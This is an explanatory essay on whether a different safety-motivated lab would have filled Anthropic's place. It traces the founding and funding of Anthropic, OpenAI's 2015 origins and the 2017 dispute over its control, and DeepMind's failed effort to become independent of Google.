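# Whether another safety-motivated frontier lab would have filled Anthropic's place

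## Anthropic's founding and the place it came to occupy

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company best known for its Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 and gave the danger of advanced AI as a main reason. It is now one of a handful of frontier labs, organisations that train some of the most capable AI models of their day.

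Other people have founded labs, or tried to, for similar reasons. OpenAI itself began that way in 2015. The heads of DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought, spent years trying to get it out of Google's control. Conjecture, xAI, LawZero and Safe Superintelligence came later. The number of attempts suggests that Anthropic's founding may have been less unusual than it looks from 2026. If Anthropic had never existed, would a different safety-motivated lab (one whose founders gave the danger of advanced AI as a main reason for founding it, whatever it did later) have taken its place? The answer matters both to people who credit Anthropic with making the industry safer and to people who blame it for speeding the industry up, because the size of either effect depends on what would have existed instead.

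### The departure from OpenAI

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years, along with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the large language models that made OpenAI well known. The announcement was cordial. OpenAI expected their new project to "focus less on product development and more on research".

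Counts of how many people left OpenAI for Anthropic vary with the cut-off date. Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, said in an interview that McDowell (2026) published that seven people left at first, all of them co-founders, and that others followed shortly afterwards. Commenters on the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* collected names as they surfaced, including Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, with departures continuing into February 2021. By June, *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) reported at least eleven, including the two Amodeis. They were a working team that moved more or less whole. Daniela Amodei recalled that she and her brother had between them managed the other five co-founders at OpenAI, and that some of the group had known each other for fifteen years.

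Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left OpenAI because it did not trust the company's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought they took safety too lightly. Some also said that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. The Decoder describes a longer quarrel, which began with differences between Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman in 2016 and later included a dispute over control of the language model projects. By 2020, Amodei repeatedly felt sidelined.

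Amodei's own account, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, leaves out personalities. He denied that the group left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or over commercialisation as such, and noted that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to bring very powerful AI into the world, and about whether safety was more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust, do the thing your own way, and let others copy it if it works. Business Today (2026) reported him as saying more bluntly in June 2026 that there is no point in arguing with people whose vision you do not share and whom you do not trust. His sister describes the group as "running towards something versus running away from something".

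Everyone quoted here has a stake in the story, and the founders had good reason to present their exit as a matter of principle, but most of the accounts agree on the distrust. Which motives led them to leave matters for the counterfactual. Many people worried about AI safety by 2020, so if that worry was enough, such a lab could easily have been founded some other way. The founding looks more like an accident if it also took a particular falling-out between a head of research and a chief executive.

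### The argument for building at the frontier

Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two years after its founding. It started from the premises that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Many people accepted both premises without concluding that they should build such systems. Anthropic further claimed that safety research has to be done on frontier models, so some institution must both have such models and put safety first.

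Anthropic gave four reasons for this. First, the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and researchers need such systems to study them. Second, some safety methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them, work only on large models. Third, safety properties change as models grow, and somebody has to track the changes. Fourth, if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models. In a footnote, the company considered the cheaper alternative of a research institute renting access to another company's model, but held that work on a model's internals, or on how training shapes it, requires developing the model in-house.

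The company acknowledged that building dangerous technology in order to study it might hasten its arrival, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found the company's essay unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives, which he thought would put founders, funders and staff under enormous pressure to accelerate, whatever they intended. He also saw no account of how Anthropic's work would affect other labs. His point about incentives would apply equally to any replacement, since a lab that accepted the frontier argument would need similar investors and computers.

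Amodei argues that Anthropic can influence other labs through what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice, gains customers or recruits by it, and rivals copy it. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) splits the founding thesis into two claims. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful labs reach the frontier, so careful labs should be there. The second is that their presence there will lead other labs to adopt better practices.

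*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the current wording of the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which is that it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This compares Anthropic with a less careful developer in the same place. If another safety-motivated lab would have filled that place, this is the wrong comparison, and the case for founding Anthropic in particular, rather than for having such labs in general, is weaker.

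### From $124 million to the largest share offering on record

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included James McClave, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The money was for computing-heavy research into large AI systems that people could steer and interpret, and Amodei expected to focus on research for the time being.

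Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022, seven months before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Anthropic had about 40 staff when it announced the round.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the stock closed its first day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The price has swung widely since. The offering raised a record $81 billion, about 650 times the size of the 2021 round. Nolan puts the staff at more than 5,000.

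Spending has grown on the same scale. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's commitments for computing power and infrastructure over the coming years add up to $900 billion, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the prospectus as putting the total nearer $800 billion. A sum like $124 million could start a future frontier lab in 2021, but on either figure it would not come close to keeping one at the frontier now, so a replacement that arrived late would have needed far more money.

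The founders have kept control of the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Anthropic's conduct therefore still depends to an unusual degree on seven particular people, and different people would have run a replacement lab.

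### The roles that make up Anthropic's place

"Anthropic's place" is shorthand for several roles that one company happens to combine.

Anthropic trains frontier models, though this was less clearly the plan at the start than it now appears. It had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) describes about 50 staff debating a release that summer. Some feared that a successful release would make other labs rush out their own chatbots, and Amodei shared that fear enough to hold Claude back. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic introduced Claude publicly the following March, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company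 would release only second-best models, then pushed the frontier without admitting the change. Whatever the leaders promised, a replacement lab could have kept to releasing only second-best models, and it would then have only partly filled Anthropic's role as a frontier developer.

Anthropic publishes safety research, including work on mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that a person can read. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. It includes Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in December 2022, in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles and its judgements serve as training feedback. Anthropic generally does not publish research that only makes models more capable.

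In *Core views*, Anthropic promised to commit publicly to training models past certain capability levels only if it could meet matching safety standards. It then published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety framework, meaning a set of company rules that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have similar frameworks, though Dubach warns that shared regulatory pressure could explain the similarity. He also cites a report in *Time* that Anthropic has since replaced its flagship safety pledge with a non-binding framework. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether a replacement lab should have to match the original promise or the looser framework.

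Anthropic's policy work is harder to characterize because people disagree about what its positions were. Lansing says the company opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in July 2024 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Amodei remembers Anthropic as the only AI company that "felt positively in a very detailed way" about SB 1047, while Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were staunchly against it. Anthropic has also argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. When the US Department of Defense sought to renegotiate terms that barred Claude from mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic refused. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction.

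Lastly, Anthropic has given safety-minded people somewhere to work. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. People also kept leaving OpenAI. A former governance researcher there told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half the staff who had worked on long-term risks left within a few months in 2024. Some of OpenAI's best-known people went to Anthropic, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who then moved to another start-up, as the forum post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* records. Anthropic's standing among safety-minded people has weakened lately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI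 safety community", and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026 and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters.

A replacement (a different lab that would have filled all or part of this place) need not have taken on every role. A small institute could have hired worried researchers and published good papers without ever training a leading model. A frontier lab with an equally sincere founding statement might have published no rules, or stayed out of politics. But the roles depend on one another. In Dubach's account of the thesis, being at the frontier lets Anthropic attract the best researchers, gives it credibility with governments, and makes rivals pay attention to its practices. If that is right, a lab behind the frontier would have been less effective in the other roles, even if it took on all of them.

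### Four tests for a replacement

"Would someone else have done it?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Existence: would anyone have founded another safety-motivated lab?
2. Timing: how soon after 2021 would it have started?
3. Reach: would it have got to the frontier, with the money, computers and staff to stay there?
4. Conduct: would it have acted as Anthropic did, in its research, its rules, its politics and its decisions about what to release?

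Another safety-motivated lab could have been founded and still filled almost none of Anthropic's place, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that Anthropic never forms, and that in 2025 ten researchers at a large technology company become alarmed about where AI is heading, resign, and found a lab called Lantern to build safe AI. Lantern passes the existence test, but it starts four years after Anthropic did, when the race that followed ChatGPT is already well under way. It raises $300 million, which buys models far behind the best. By its second year it is short of cash, so it sells customer-service software, stops publishing, and lobbies against a safety bill on the grounds that small firms cannot afford the paperwork.

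Timing and reach are matters of degree, and they interact, because the cost of getting to the frontier has risen so fast that a lab founded two years later could arrive there much more than two years later. The phrase "had Anthropic never existed" is also somewhat vague. The seven might have stayed at OpenAI, unhappy, and left in 2022, or they might have scattered to universities and other companies. The clearest version keeps history the same up to December 2020 and removes only the joint founding, so the worried researchers and willing investors still exist and what they do next is left open.

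People give two simple answers to this question. The first is that someone else would have founded such a lab anyway. The argument for this is that worry about AI safety was widespread, investors such as Tallinn were ready to fund a lab, and OpenAI lost a second wave of safety staff in 2024, after the first had left for Anthropic. The second answer is that only Anthropic's founders could have done it. They had worked out the scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, data and computing power, and had led the effort to train GPT-3, so in 2021 very few people knew as much about building such systems. They also trusted each other enough to leave together.

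Anthropic does not state the second view in its strongest form. During a public quarrel with the chipmaker Nvidia, it told Fortune (2025) that Amodei had never claimed that "only Anthropic" could build AI safely. Amodei also told Fridman that it does not matter who started the race to the top. But Anthropic could believe that others can build AI safely now and still have been the only safety-motivated frontier lab that would have started in 2021.

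Both answers use evidence for one test to settle the others. "Someone would have done it anyway" relies on the number of people who wanted such a lab, which is good evidence that one would have existed but little evidence of its reach or conduct. "Only this group could have" relies on how few people could have trained a frontier model in 2021, which is relevant to reach but doesn't show that nobody else would have tried.

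## OpenAI in 2015, a lab founded as a safer alternative to DeepMind

A group of people worried about AI founded OpenAI in 2015, five years before Anthropic's founders left it, because they thought the world's leading AI lab, DeepMind, was in the wrong hands. DeepMind's founders had also started their lab believing that AI was dangerous and that they were the right people to handle it. So by 2021 people had already used roughly the same reasoning to start two frontier labs.

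### DeepMind and its conditions of sale

In 2009 Shane Legg, an AI researcher in London, gave a lecture on the danger of superintelligent machines, which would far surpass people at thinking. He found an ally in Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do.

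Few investors cared about AI in 2010. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes how Hassabis met one, Peter Thiel, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher at the centre of a community preoccupied with the technology's dangers. Thiel and his venture firm put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised (total from *DeepMind and Google*). Thiel did not share the founders' worry about AI's dangers. He had said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence outstrips ours, would take too long to arrive.

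Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, picked up the worry from Hassabis, whom he met in 2012. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) recounts their conversation in the SpaceX canteen. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on its work.

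Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. Then Google paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his graduate students. Hassabis concluded that a small company could not compete with that kind of spending and that he had to sell. He and his co-founders would sell only on the conditions that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI it built. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google agreed to them and bought DeepMind in January 2014. Reports of the price range from $500 million to $650 million.

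Musk and another investor, Luke Nosek, tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind by looking for other financing. They also spent an hour on Skype pleading with Hassabis, and Musk told him that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, should not control the future of AI. Hassabis seems to have chosen Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The first safety-motivated lab to reach the frontier therefore gave up its independence in less than four years because it could not fund itself.

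### The board meeting at SpaceX

The oversight board met only once, on 14 August 2015, at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. Musk came away thinking the board was a sham, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking another form of independence from Google.

Hassabis had his own grievance. He had hoped the best researchers would build AGI together in one careful team, something like the Manhattan Project. Within four months of the meeting, Musk had co-founded a competing lab with Hoffman's support. Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, calls this a "double-cross" by two men whom Hassabis had invited in good faith.

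Musk may well have made use of what he heard, but he had agreed to the rival lab before the meeting took place. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed him about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with many of the world's top fifty or so researchers and a nonprofit to hold the technology on the world's behalf. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a transcript of correspondence released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, reproduces the email. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan with a starting team of seven to ten people, a five-man governing board, and safety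 as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied "Agree on all" the same night.

That was seven weeks before he hosted DeepMind's board. Isaacson gives a different order, placing the SpaceX meeting some time before May 2015, but Metz and colleagues give an exact date and cite three people familiar with the meeting. If their date is right, a rival was already in preparation when Musk heard DeepMind's plans. That would arguably make the double-cross worse, and it would also mean that the meeting's failure did not cause OpenAI's founding.

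Musk's favourite explanation has a similar problem with dates. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit, he testified that "the reason OpenAI exists" is that Page once called him a "specieist", by which Page meant someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place the insult at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, after he had agreed to Altman's plan. Isaacson places it at a party in 2013, which would fit Musk's story better. Whichever date is correct, the written proposal came from Altman, and his argument did not depend on the insult.

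Anyone who believed that AI was coming and distrusted whoever was ahead could have accepted Altman's argument. Anthropic's founders later accepted a version of it, with OpenAI as the company they distrusted. This matters for the counterfactual about Anthropic because we could infer little about what other people would do from a lab that owed its existence to a quarrel beside a swimming pool, which could easily not have happened.

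Both versions of the argument start from the premise that abstaining will not stop the technology, but they emphasize different dangers. Altman and Musk mainly feared concentration of power. Altman wrote of "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Over dinner, the two men discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and decided that many would be safer. Anthropic's founders worried more about whether anyone knew how to make a powerful system behave.

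The plan to distribute AI widely met with an objection almost at once. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the transcript, warned Musk that releasing AI openly would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to the founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything in the meantime was good for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

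### From a dinner to a public launch

Soon after the birthday party, Musk dined with Altman and several researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley. According to Metz and colleagues, Dario Amodei was also "on hand when OpenAI was born", five years before he founded Anthropic and became its chief executive.

Over the autumn the plan came to include safety controls. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises an October email in which Altman proposed a safety board, initially made up of himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. In November Altman said he would write into the bylaws that the board had to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk suggested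 calling the lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". Because he wrote this privately to a partner and not for an audience, it is probably the best evidence that OpenAI was a safety-motivated lab as well as an anti-Google one.

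The lab still needed money and people. Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told the others to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else did. He contributed about $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Sutskever was the most important recruit. He worked at Google, and OpenAI won him over with a salary that Fortune (2023) puts at $1.9 million. Page was so angry about the hire that he refused to see Musk again. On launch day, 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Sutskever committed to joining that day, and OpenAI published the announcement in the afternoon. Most of the founding team had agreed to $175,000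 a year, which OpenAI soon raised to $275,000. Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of the researchers about $1.25 million.

At least in 2015, a new lab with a mission could hire leading researchers away from much richer companies. It is less clear that it could have done so without Musk, who offered to telephone anyone who was wavering and whose name made the billion-dollar pledge believable. Altman had good reason to play down Musk's role by the time of the trial, but he still called him a "critical contributor" to the early days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

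### The 2017 quarrel over control

The nonprofit lasted in its original form for a little over three years, but Musk had doubts about it within the first year. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move", because people there felt less urgency.

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that researchers had learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, so the smallest computing cluster that could keep a lab competitive had grown 10 to 100 times. The following month Sutskever asked to expand OpenAI's stock of GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000. He guessed that AGI would eventually take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024), a timeline written for the company's fight with Musk, states that everyone including Musk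 agreed that summer on a for-profit company as the next step. OpenAI is not a neutral source, but the emails it published support this.

They could not agree on who would run it. On 11 August an OpenAI system beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. In the negotiations that followed, he asked to hold a majority of the shares and be chief executive. Under one draft, he would have held 51.2% of the company, and Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, about 11% each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. He also said he would not be comfortable with less than a quarter of the influence.

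Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September they changed their minds and wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive so badly, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. The founders had started OpenAI less than two years earlier because they did not trust the people in charge of DeepMind, and they had now stopped trusting each other for much the same reason.

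Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The staff did not want to work there, and he left in February 2018. That December he told the others that without a dramatic change in its execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He told them to raise billions a year immediately or forget it. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, which limits what investors can earn, under the control of the original nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

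Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had in effect stolen a charity. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The judge adopted the verdict as her own, and Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS. The witnesses contradicted each other about motives. Altman testified that it was Musk who had wanted to seize control (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). He also argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money (Axios, 2026, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*).

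The old emails are better evidence than the testimony because their writers did not yet have a $150 billion claim to win or defend. They support Altman on one point, that Musk was willing to drop the pure nonprofit if he could control what replaced it. They also include an early sign of unease among people who cared about safety. According to a September 2017 message that Field describes, Altman had mentioned that Holden Karnofsky, an effective altruism leader, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

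### How OpenAI does on the four tests

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI opened less than two years later. A prediction at the time of the sale that someone would soon found another safety-motivated lab would therefore have been correct.

OpenAI also reached the frontier, but this took longer and made it reliant on a larger company. It released GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, four and a half years after its launch, and ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Musk's forecast of a zero per cent chance was badly wrong, but he was right that OpenAI could not get there on donations. DeepMind had reached the frontier with Google's computers, and OpenAI did it with Microsoft's. Anthropic took $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google in 2023. None of these three labs stayed at the frontier without a technology giant behind it, which is a reason to doubt that a replacement for Anthropic would have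 done so.

Conduct is where OpenAI disappointed some of the people who had believed in it. Metz and colleagues report, citing five people familiar with the matter, that Amodei and other researchers asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and left only after they failed. Amodei's objection, on this account, was that the Microsoft deal was taking OpenAI in a very commercial direction, although he has since denied leaving over the deal. If the report is correct, founding Anthropic was the group's second choice. Had the board sided with them, there would have been no Anthropic, and perhaps less demand for one, because the people who wanted a safer lab would have been running OpenAI. (The board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.)

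According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. If he is right, one safety-motivated lab abandoned its caution partly out of fear of another, and a replacement for Anthropic that worked on chatbots might have set off the same reaction.

### A recurring process or one chain of people

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded by people worried about AI, but the three groups were so closely connected that they are weak evidence that a fourth would have founded a lab if Anthropic's had not. Hassabis taught Musk to worry about AI, Musk co-founded OpenAI to counter Hassabis, and Amodei, who was at OpenAI at the start, later left to found Anthropic.

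Anthropic's first investors came from the same small circle as the people around DeepMind and OpenAI. Schmidt, who sat in on DeepMind's board meeting at SpaceX, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. So did Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had proposed for OpenAI's governing board in June 2015. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and LittleSis, a volunteer-edited database, lists both him and Musk among DeepMind's early owners. The Future of Life Institute held a conference in January 2015, before any of the emails about OpenAI. Its programme lists Musk and Tallinn among the speakers in a session on runaway machine intelligence, with Legg and Yudkowsky on the panel.

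This weakens the inference a good deal. If each founding helped cause the next, the three are closer to one event than to three independent ones, and we cannot infer from them how often unconnected people would do the same thing. If a conversation in the SpaceX canteen in 2012 had gone differently, OpenAI might never have been founded, and so neither might Anthropic.

But this counterfactual removes only Anthropic's founding. The same circle of people would still have had money and a habit of starting a new lab when they distrusted an existing one, and OpenAI would still have made its deal with Microsoft. So even if the earlier labs came from a single connected group, that group could have founded another.

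People who could train a frontier model were scarcer in the chain, and several of the best were among the seven. OpenAI's founders had no ready-made team in 2015 but assembled one in a few months from Google, universities and elsewhere, which suggests that another lab could have done the same. That team then needed more than four years to produce GPT-3, however, so another lab might also have been slow. The case for a recurring process would be much stronger if people with no ties to this circle had also founded a lab on safety grounds.

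## DeepMind's failed attempt to leave Google, 2015 to 2021

DeepMind's founders tried for about six years to get their lab out of Google's control, and failed. Their attempt is the best-documented case of an independent, safety-motivated lab almost being created, and it shows what can go wrong even with a world-leading research team and a backer willing to promise $1 billion. But the founders belonged to the same circle as the people behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so the attempt is not evidence that unconnected people would have founded such a lab.

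DeepMind's founders wanted a spinout, a new company formed by people or a unit leaving an existing one, with or without that company's consent. They needed Google to agree because they wanted to take the whole lab with them, whereas Anthropic's founders resigned from OpenAI.

### The contract behind the 2014 sale

When Google bought DeepMind, it promised an oversight board and backed the promise with a contract. *DeepMind and Google* revealed in 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London drew up in the year before the sale. Under the agreement, an Ethics Board would control any core AGI technology DeepMind created. All three founders reportedly sat on the board. A person familiar with the sale thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. DeepMind refused to answer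 detailed questions about the agreement.

The agreement protected something that did not exist yet. It evidently gave DeepMind no right to leave, since the founders spent years asking for one. After the board's only meeting, at SpaceX in August 2015, the founders began to seek stronger protection.

The same article reported that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games, so Hassabis did not strictly need a buyer. This complicates the usual explanation of why he sold. DeepMind may still have had too little money to keep up with Google, even if it had enough to survive.

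### Project Mario

Mallaby gives the fullest account of the attempt, which was code-named Project Mario. The founders first proposed a new nine-member board for DeepMind, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company from 2015) and three from outside both. A majority required five votes, so neither side could have outvoted the other without the support of at least two independent members. The proposal would have given DeepMind much more control than it had through a review board that met once, while Alphabet would have kept funding a lab in which it had a third of the votes.

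The negotiations produced a term sheet, an outline of a possible deal, in 2016. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected. The deal would have loosened Google's hold on its most famous AI researchers at an awkward time. Pichai was telling shareholders that the world was moving from "mobile first" to "AI first", and DeepMind's program AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go in a match that 280 million people watched.

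The founders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion of it. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book, adds that lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to let DeepMind go. Hoffman was a surprising choice because he was one of the two men whom Mallaby accuses of double-crossing Hassabis over OpenAI. Hassabis may have forgiven him quickly, or he may have had few other people to ask for that much money.

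People don't always pay what they pledge, as Musk's promises to OpenAI show. Still, Hoffman alone offered eight times what Anthropic raised in its first round, which suggests that money was not the main obstacle to DeepMind's independence. The sums were also reasonable for the time. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, or about $660 million. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have covered about a year and a half of losses, and the full $5 billion between seven and eight years.

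The founders wanted to turn DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company". Company law has no such category, and Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal later reported that the founders had suggested the legal structure of a nonprofit. Their reason, according to The Verge's summary of Olson's story (*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, 2021), was that AI this powerful "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI out of much the same fear, specifically about Google, and by 2017 DeepMind's founders were making the argument to Google itself.

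In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff about the plan, and then had to reverse the announcement. Founders do not usually tell hundreds of employees that their company's ownership is changing unless they expect it to happen, so for a while in 2017 the people who knew most about the negotiations seem to have thought they had succeeded.

The negotiators drew up another term sheet in 2018, for $15 billion over ten years. At $1.5 billion a year, that was more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019, and it probably looked generous to everyone involved. But according to Axios, OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 alone, so money meant to last DeepMind until about 2028 would have paid for roughly one year at the frontier in 2026.

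Google was meanwhile increasing its control over DeepMind. In November 2018 it announced its own health division, which took over DeepMind's commercial health work, according to 9to5Google. Suleyman had led that work since 2016 and had set up an independent panel to review it. A source close to DeepMind told *1843* magazine, for its article *DeepMind and Google*, that Alphabet had also made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hassabis's share was probably worth around £100 million.

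In December 2019, DeepMind lost two of the people most useful to its attempt to leave Google. The Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind* records that Suleyman announced he was leaving for a policy job at Google. Larry Page, whom the *1843* article had called a sympathiser and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive. Pichai, who had objected to the plan in 2016, replaced him.

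DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. Google's stated reason was that a nonprofit structure made no sense after all the money it had put into the lab. A review council that Olson described as "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's future work. Although DeepMind had planned to raise $5 billion and leave, it told The Verge that it had explored different structures "within the Alphabet group" over the years and was proud to have both autonomy and Alphabet's support.

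### Contracts, research and a lawsuit nobody wanted

Google could have refused in 2016, but it kept talking for five years, which suggests that Hassabis had some leverage. Many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google, and if he had left, some of them would probably have followed him or gone to a competitor. Continuing to talk was less trouble than losing them, and it kept the team together. It's hard to know whether Google ever meant to agree or was mostly delaying, and Page and Pichai may have had different intentions.

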